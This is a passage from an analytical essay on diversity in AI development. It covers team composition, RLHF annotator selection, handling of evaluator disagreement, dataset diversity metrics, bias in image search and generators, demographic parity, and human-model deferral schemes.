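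| Fair features rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness score (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rated 1 or risky features rated 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected more of the risky features, but the heterosexual pairs gave top priority to more of the fair ones. The overall gap of 0.42 amounts to five or six of the 208 relevant ratings that the diverse pairs made. Magalhães and colleagues ran no inferential test because the sample was small, so chance could explain the gap. The difference in the last row is even less certain. When the published averages are converted back into counts, the diverse pairs have one rating too few and the heterosexual pairs have one too many. If a single mistake was counted in the wrong group, correcting it reverses the order, to 2.23 against 2.21.

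This study is also hard to count as evidence against diversity, for a different reason. The researchers described diverse pairs as thoughtful when they gave fair features a middling 2 or 3, but described heterosexual pairs as hesitant when they gave risky features the same ratings. The researchers had no hypothesis in advance. They decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation after collecting data on several characteristics, partly because this divided the pairs into groups of similar size. A repeat would be more convincing if the comparison and scoring were fixed beforehand.

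The experiment also does not show which pathway was at work. The researchers paired students at random and learned their sexual orientation only afterward, from private forms that partners did not see. Some students may have known or guessed their partner's orientation, but the diverse pairs did not necessarily see themselves as different. If the small advantage is real, it may have come from what the students knew rather than from how they expected their partners to think.

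Practitioners are more confident about the benefits of diversity. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, gathered accounts from 25 people working on four AI projects at one software company. Participants said diversity exposed bias, encouraged empathy, countered discrimination, made decisions fairer, combined expertise and acted as a general safeguard. One participant on a sign language translation project said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". Another participant described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin.

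These accounts suggest how diversity could help, but the study did not compare the resulting systems with those of less diverse teams. Nobody emphasized drawbacks, although earlier research had found conflict and communication problems. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the focus on reducing bias and a wish to give acceptable answers may partly explain this. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, by de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (August 2026), reported that practitioners see a homogeneous team as one of six warning signs of bias. That study also drew on 25 professionals and apparently the same four projects, so it adds little independent support.

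### Who labels the data

Labelers influence a system even if they never meet its designers, because the model learns to reproduce their judgments. In hate speech detection, the right kind of diversity depends on why labelers might miss something. Spanish insults vary from country to country, so a developer might seek representative diversity by recruiting labelers from each region in proportion to the text, and might send them posts in their own dialect. But people who share a dialect may still overlook a demeaning term that the majority uses routinely. If the targets of abuse recognize it more reliably, the developer has a reason to seek normic diversity instead. However, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that reading abuse can damage labelers' mental health, and that the harm may be greater for the people it targets.

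Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite evidence that labelers perform worse on one dialect of English than another, and that the size of this gap varies among labelers. They say only that it is "plausible" that identity explains part of the variation. They ask researchers to report the demographics of labeling panels as standard practice, which is necessary for checking this explanation.

Identity can also affect data that doesn't come from labelers. In one experiment, Black men were more likely to agree to preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. A model trained on those patients' later health would partly reflect who had treated them.

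### What annotators are for

More recently, labelers, also called annotators, have helped train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They compare a language model's answers, and developers use their preferences to train the model to give answers people would rate highly. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what these judgments are supposed to contribute. Annotators might extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The table has four rows because evidence can concern either the facts or a community's opinions.

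| What annotators do | Whom to recruit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Is its advice on a medication dose correct? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? |
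| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should it take a stance on a political controversy? |

If annotators are there only to apply the designers' judgment, complaints about their lack of diversity are misplaced. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning their model to "our preferences" and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. If the aim is to discover which answers cause harm, Coyne thinks a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions, because people outside a group often fail to foresee what will hurt its members. If annotators are meant to have the authority to speak for the public, they must be representative of it, because nobody elected them.

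Given these distinctions, a developer contradicts a claim to consult the public by removing annotators for disagreeing with the designers. The distinctions also show a limit of demographic reporting. A list of ages and ethnicities helps to check whether the annotators represent the public, but not whether the developer gave their judgments any weight.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. This leaves developers to decide which questions go to the public, and a company has an obvious interest in keeping the important ones for itself.

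### Keeping disagreement

Coyne thinks a simple majority vote among annotators is usually defensible for factual questions. The standard argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time.

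Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe cases in which most evaluators are wrong. Suppose one evaluator sees that a chatbot's answer could reveal someone's identity, because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about the dataset and call the answer safe. Whether the answer is dangerous is a question of fact, and her colleagues are mistaken. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They add that it can also be informative in medical labeling and security testing.

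They call the general problem *perspectival homogenization*. It occurs when the way an AI system is designed, evaluated or aligned unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement or diversity of perspectives. If two of ten annotators recognize a post as hateful, a majority vote erases their view, while an average reduces it to a score of 0.2. Developers can also lose the disagreement earlier, by recruiting too few people who would recognize the post as hateful, or later, by publishing only the final labels.

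Fazelpour and Fleisher offer four reasons to value disagreement:

- People with different perspectives bring different knowledge and may exchange it more carefully, as the two pathways describe.
- People who have achieved a marginalized standpoint may recognize harms that others miss.
- People who disagree have to give reasons, look for further evidence and examine the other side's case.
- The existence of disagreement is itself evidence about how confident anyone should be.

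Fazelpour and De-Arteaga apply these reasons at three stages of a task. Before it starts, developers should ask whether disagreement could be informative and whose views they need. Recruiting more people from a marginalized group may not be enough, so Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organizations, whose members are more likely to have thought critically about the problem. During the task, developers decide whether people can exchange views and explain their judgments. Afterward, developers should record the disagreements and tell users about them.

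The definition relies heavily on the words "relevant" and "unjustifiably". Some dissenters are mistaken, and a developer who doesn't know the right answer may struggle to tell them from the evaluator who spotted the privacy risk. Asking annotators for their reasons helps, because a good reason can persuade people who would have dismissed a lone vote.

Fazelpour and Fleisher go too far, though, when they write that the benefits of diversity "do not stem from aggregating isolated judgments". In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, averaging the predictions of men and women who had worked alone improved performance. Discussion can also spread errors and create pressure to agree. One compromise would be to collect independent judgments first, then show people one another's reasons.

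### Emergent expertise

Communication is central to Stinson and Vlaad's account of diversity. They use "emergent expertise" to mean knowledge that a group gains by combining different types of expertise and no member could have reached alone. It depends on members being able to communicate across those types. Stinson and Vlaad count lived experience as a form of expertise, and point to AIDS research, in which affected communities and scientists worked together.

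Their main example is an automatic soap dispenser that, in a widely shared video, worked for a white man's hand and a white paper towel but not for a Black man's hand. Any competent engineer could have tested it on different skin tones, as some viewers replied, but computer scientists often test programs on themselves first. Stinson and Vlaad found that the three most cited papers on face recognition all included their authors' faces among the test images. A team with a wider range of skin tones would be more likely to find such a fault by accident.

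They nonetheless consider this kind of representation a weak basis for diversity. Most AI systems do not detect skin, a small company cannot employ someone from every affected group, and no individual can speak for all of them. A single recruit without allies or power may change nothing. Emergent expertise makes diversity a property of the whole network, which may also keep individuals from being labeled "diversity hires".

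This is a useful correction to hiring by headcount, and it fits the account of the deaf colleague better than token representation does. But Stinson and Vlaad rely partly on simulations in which diverse groups beat groups of top performers, and those results depend on the task. Like the business case, their appeal to better technical results gives a company no reason to keep a diverse team that produces no improvement.

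### When a team disagrees about success

All of these proposals depend on people being able to recognize a better result, but a diverse team may disagree about what "better" means. Its members may prefer different measures of fairness, some of which can't be satisfied together. The members may also take longer to agree, or split into camps and never agree. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say they have no general solution, but they offer some advice.

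Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest discussing what to do before discussing the values behind it, because people with different values can support the same action. On a loan project, one person might want equal approval rates across ethnic groups and another equal error rates, yet both might agree to drop a rule that singles out poor neighborhoods. This approach won't settle cases where the two measures require different systems. For deeper disagreements, they point to work in political philosophy on bargaining between people who see the task differently. A bargain can still favor whoever has more power, which matters if the team recruited some members because others had excluded them.

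They also warn against looking only at the short term. A single decision may force a choice between two measures of fairness, but a series of interventions over several years could satisfy both. Similarly, making a team more inclusive may slow its work at first but later help its members use one another's knowledge. A team with a deadline next month still has to choose, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that the choice will depend on its values.

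## Diversity in training data, model outputs and human-AI decisions

The people whose photographs or records make up a dataset can't question one another as colleagues on a mixed team can, so Fazelpour and De-Arteaga set both pathways aside at this stage. A dataset's diversity has its effect through the algorithm that learns from it and any processing engineers do before and after training. Evidence about teams can't show that diverse data will help, because that depends on what a particular algorithm does with more or fewer examples of a group.

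### Two papers that seem to disagree

A developer may want a dataset to include a diverse mix of people and also to cover the full range of features, the measurable characteristics that an algorithm learns from. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that one paper suggested a trade-off between these aims while another found that they align. They think the two papers used different concepts of diversity. A sample that represents a population in every feature also represents its mix of groups, so coverage is compatible with representative diversity but conflicts with egalitarian diversity whenever the groups differ in size.

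The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't fit the two papers well. In *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (2016), Celis, Deshpande and colleagues tested ways of picking a small set of pictures from a collection of male and female scientists and painters. They scored the mix of people by Shannon entropy, which, like Blau's index, is highest when the groups have equal shares. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are right that this is egalitarian. The other score measures how much the pictures differ from each other, not how well they represent the collection, so a set of unusual pictures can score higher than a typical sample. It treats each picture as an arrow in a space of visual features and takes the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1 with similarity *s*, this is 1 − *s*², so two pictures score 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 if it is 0.1.

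When the collection had as many men as women, requiring an equal split caused no significant loss of visual variety. A loss appeared when men were scarce, because the algorithm had few pictures of them to choose from. Celis and colleagues expected this loss to shrink if the smaller group grew in number, even with its proportion unchanged. This suggests that the conflict comes from a shortage of pictures, whereas in Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's explanation it depends on proportions. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (2018), which develops the same method, likewise states that there is "no intrinsic barrier" to having both an equal split and visual variety.

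The other paper, *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), fits even less well. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish define coverage as a minimum number of examples, about 30 as a rule of thumb, for each combination of attributes, such as widowed Hispanic people. They write that representative data is not enough, because a small group can appear in the right proportion and still supply too few examples to learn from. They also describe their measure as a generalization of the entropy score.

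A minimum count isn't quite the same as evenness either. A dataset with 10,000 people from one group and 30 from another meets a threshold of 30, but its Blau's index is only 0.006. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are right that the two papers are compatible because they measured different things, but those things were visual variety and minimum counts. None of the three concepts of diversity captures having enough examples.

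A model can perform poorly for a group when its training data include too few examples of that group. Asudeh and colleagues examined the records of 6,889 people in a dataset that journalists had compiled to investigate racial bias in predictions of reoffending. Only two were widowed Hispanics, and both had reoffended, so a model might learn to predict that all widowed Hispanics will reoffend. The researchers then trained a classifier on data that included between 0 and 80 Hispanic women and tested it on 20 others. It was right about fewer than half of the 20 when the training data included no Hispanic women. Its accuracy for them rose as the researchers added more, but its overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so anyone who checked only the overall figure would have missed the problem. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because each of the 20 women in the test counts for 5 percentage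 points.

### How many examples from each group?

The choice between representative and egalitarian diversity involves a measurable trade-off even for a test set, the data developers use to check a finished model. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to a majority and 10% to a minority, and the model's true error rate is 20% for both. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*) for *n* cases. To estimate the population-wide error rate, the developer weights the two groups' results 90 to 10.

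| Test set of 1,000 | Minority cases | Standard error: minority's error rate | Standard error: gap between groups | Standard error: population-wide error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative (900 and 100) | 100 | 4.0 points | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Even (500 and 500) | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

The representative set is better for estimating how often the model fails overall, but a developer who wants to know whether it fails more often for the minority should accept a slightly worse overall estimate in exchange for a much better comparison. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga make a similar point about training data. Sampling a small group in proportion to its size can leave the model less accurate for that group, but this is a conflict between fairness and *representative* diversity, and it matters only if there is some reason to want representative data.

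Proportional training data may not even be best for the population as a whole. *Representation Matters* (2021) models how accuracy for each group improves with more examples. If accuracy improves at the same rate for each group with its own data, the mix that minimizes population-wide error includes more of the minority than its share of the population, because a group's first examples improve accuracy more than later ones. For example, if each group's avoidable error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples, the best training set for the 90/10 population is about 19% minority.

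That calculation assumes that a group benefits only from its own examples, which is often false. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already had some training, using datasets of a fixed size and varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate on older patients whether the added data contained only older patients or none. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the added data left that source out. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

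Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If it represents old and young patients' X-rays in nearly the same way, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. They proved this only for models in which further training changes just the last layer. A developer could therefore measure how differently a model represents the groups before paying for more data. But the models in the study had already trained on a random sample of the original data, so "none" meant no data from a group in the second round of training. The classifier that failed Hispanic women, by contrast, had no Hispanic women in its training data at all.

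The attribute that matters may not be a social one. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* reports on models trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, using all the data, one sex only or one scanner only. Accuracy dropped sharply with a single scanner, and a radiology resident also named scanners as the main source of diversity in practice. Image diversity scores computed from the dataset alone correlated weakly with accuracy, while one that compared the dataset with a reference set correlated more strongly. These correlations are rough because there were only five versions of the dataset to rank. When a second scanner was added, the models began to use signs of which scanner took the image as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

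### Measuring the diversity of a dataset

Dataset creators often don't choose a concept of diversity. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), Zhao, Andrews and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented by their creators as more diverse. The creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases, and in about three-quarters they did not discuss the limitations of their collection methods. One "diverse" collection of English-language tweets drew on six countries, including the United States and Australia, but left out English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore. Zhao and colleagues recommend that creators follow social scientists by first defining the concept, then choosing something observable to represent it, and finally checking that the measurement is repeatable and captures the concept. This is close to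 Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's advice but adds the final check.

The problem extends to the formulas used to measure diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) covers 269 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles and finds many of the measures ad hoc or unclear. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues compare 21 measures that turn texts into points in space and score how the points are spread out. They find the name "Remote-Clique" used for both the sum and the average of the distances between points. The difference matters because a sum grows with the size of the dataset.

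Su and colleagues then built datasets in which they varied the number of categories, their evenness or the differences between them, one at a time. The most popular measure, average distance, did worse than several alternatives on all three. These tests are an advance in checking whether a formula measures what it should. But all three properties belong to the dataset alone, so even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a measure can detect whether a dataset matches a population or leaves out a marginalized group. *PLDiv* (2026), which introduces another measure of this kind, warns that it does not capture fairness or demographic representation.

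### What should an image search show?

Diversity also matters in what a system produces, such as the image results for a search for "surgeon". Fazelpour and De-Arteaga show that the right concept of diversity depends on what a search engine is for. If it should mirror the world, the results should be representative, with the same proportion of women as among surgeons. If it should work more like a dictionary, which doesn't define surgeons as men even if most of them are, an egalitarian mix makes more sense. And if search results influence who people think can become a surgeon, there is a normic case for giving more space to people the profession has excluded.

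Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite the metric in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) as a rare example of a normic measure. The designer chooses socially important attributes and sets a target range for each. In the simplest version, an attribute's "presence" is 1 if its share of the results reaches the lower limit of its range and 0 otherwise. The diversity score combines the presence scores, for instance by taking the lowest. The table applies this version to ten search results under three targets.

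| Ten results | At least 5 women and 5 men | At least 3 women and 7 men, to match a workforce | At least 6 women, to favor an excluded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 women, 7 men | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 women, 5 men | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 women, 4 men | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same formula is egalitarian, representative or normic depending on the target. Mitchell and colleagues have a normic purpose, since they restrict "diversity" to attributes tied to differences in power, but they leave the target to the designer. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call the metric itself normic, although that depends on the target the designer chooses. In *Is diverse and inclusive AI trapped in the gap between reality and algorithmizability?*, Geldhauser and Diebel-Fischer object more broadly that putting such concepts into mathematics narrows them and hides problems that people have not solved.

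Counting the people from each group also misses how the pictures show them. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, results for "construction worker" show men working on modern sites, while the women appear as toys, clip art or historical nostalgia. They therefore add a separate *inclusion* score for how well the results fit a particular user. In their worked example, a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin searches for "scientist", and the system must choose two of three pictures, all of women. Each picture is scored on how well it matches her gender, skin tone and age. Choosing by the highest average score selects the first and third pictures. Choosing by the highest minimum score selects the first and second, because the third matches her skin tone least well. Both pairs include her to some degree, but neither is diverse in gender.

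In an online survey with 491 valid responses, people gave the highest diversity and inclusion ratings to sets of pictures designed to have both. But they did not cleanly separate the two ideas, and rated even the sets designed to be diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse.

### Image generators

The same choice of target applies to image generators, and several have missed more than one target at once. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares pictures from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics for 20 occupations. Women are 48% of scientists in those statistics but only 1–18% of the scientists in the pictures, which is far from both their share of the workforce and an equal split. The average shortfall of women was 27 percentage points in the oldest version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest. All four versions date from 2024 or earlier,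 so the figures don't describe the best generators of late 2026.

Other generators have differed widely. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that image generators showed about 12 percentage points more men in stereotypically male professions than US labor data do. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which uses Finnish statistics, women appeared in only 3.2% of DALL·E 3's pictures of gender-balanced occupations. Ideogram, another generator, stayed within the real-life range in every group of occupations, so a generator can learn from an unequal world without exaggerating the imbalance.

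These studies use the workforce as the standard, which reflects a representative concept of diversity. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) instead tests for a 1:1 ratio of men to women. In a job that men dominate, a generator could pass the first test and fail the second, so two studies could agree on what its images show and still disagree about whether it is biased.

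Developers can also overcorrect for a lack of diversity in generated images. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) provides 60 prompts to test for this. Some, such as "farmer", leave a person's demographics open, so varied images of people are appropriate. Others, such as "actress" or "Maasai person", specify demographics, and varying those makes the image inaccurate.

### Demographic parity and the 80 percent rule

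When an algorithm selects people for jobs or university places, the same formula can measure both diversity and possible discrimination. One such formula is demographic parity, which holds when the algorithm selects the same proportion of each group. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the algorithm shortlists 50 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so demographic parity does not hold.

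If the applicants are the right reference population, a shortlist that is 37.5% women is less representative than it could be, whatever the reason. The same gap is only grounds for investigating possible discrimination. Under the 80 percent rule, a guideline in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate creates a presumption of disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Here the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's (30/50). But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga stress that whether discrimination took place depends on how the selection worked, for example on whether the criteria were relevant to the job, and the ratio doesn't measure that.

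An algorithm can also satisfy parity without producing a shortlist that represents the general population. If 80 men and 20 women apply and the algorithm shortlists half of each, parity is perfect, but only 20% of the shortlist are women. The low number of female applicants may result from earlier selections. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that a group has less reason to prepare for an admissions test that puts it at a disadvantage, so fewer of its members apply. A university that compares each intake with its applicants could then report good representation every year while the group disappears from both.

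### Dividing work between people and models

Many algorithms only advise a person who makes the final decision. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest judging the person and the model as one team, in which each can make up for the other's weaknesses, as on the cognitive pathway. Their main example is *learning to defer*, a method from Madras and colleagues in which a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a human expert. Training accounts for the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest. The model can therefore specialize in cases that experts find hard, even if this makes it less accurate on cases they handle well.

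Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are routine and 40 are unusual. The model is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones, while an expert is right on 85% of both. The model alone gets 81 cases right and the expert alone gets 85. If the model handles the routine cases and the expert handles the unusual ones, together they get 91 right.

Gao and colleagues, including De-Arteaga, extended the idea to choosing which expert should receive a case. In the same example, suppose half of the unusual cases involve children and half involve elderly people. One expert is right on 95% of the cases involving children and 75% of those involving elderly people, and the other expert has the reverse accuracy. Assigning the cases at random still gives 91 correct decisions, but sending each case to the better expert gives 95. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that deferring brings "substantial"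 gains and that matching cases to experts can increase them, but they give no figures.

They would like to see methods that draw on experts' demographic diversity, which they say researchers have rarely studied. It would be better for such methods to track each expert's record on each kind of case than to assume it from the expert's identity.

People differ in whether they follow a model's advice. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could depart from the recommendation that came with a defendant's risk score. Judges in counties with larger Black populations were more likely to override it in favor of harsher conditions, and these differences between judges widened racial disparities. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed this effect because it arose from how judges used the recommendations. In an online experiment by Mallari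 and colleagues, predictions of reoffending also varied with the gender of the person making them, so results from one group of users may not hold for another.

Like a diverse teammate, a model helps to the extent that it is right where people are wrong. Averaging the outputs of programs written by men and women likewise helped when the programs' mistakes differed. A model trained on experts' past decisions may copy their mistakes, in which case it adds little, even if it looks accurate.

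The comparison is weaker for information elaboration, which depends partly on how people feel about disagreeing with one another. A risk score has no allegiance to any social group, and a judge can accept or ignore it without explaining the choice to a colleague. A model also has no social position from which to develop a standpoint and no claim to equal participation, so adding one to a panel does not give an excluded group a voice. Using a model can also make decisions more uniform across a system. Courts with different advisers will make different mistakes, but if they all rely on the same model, its mistakes can affect all of them at once.
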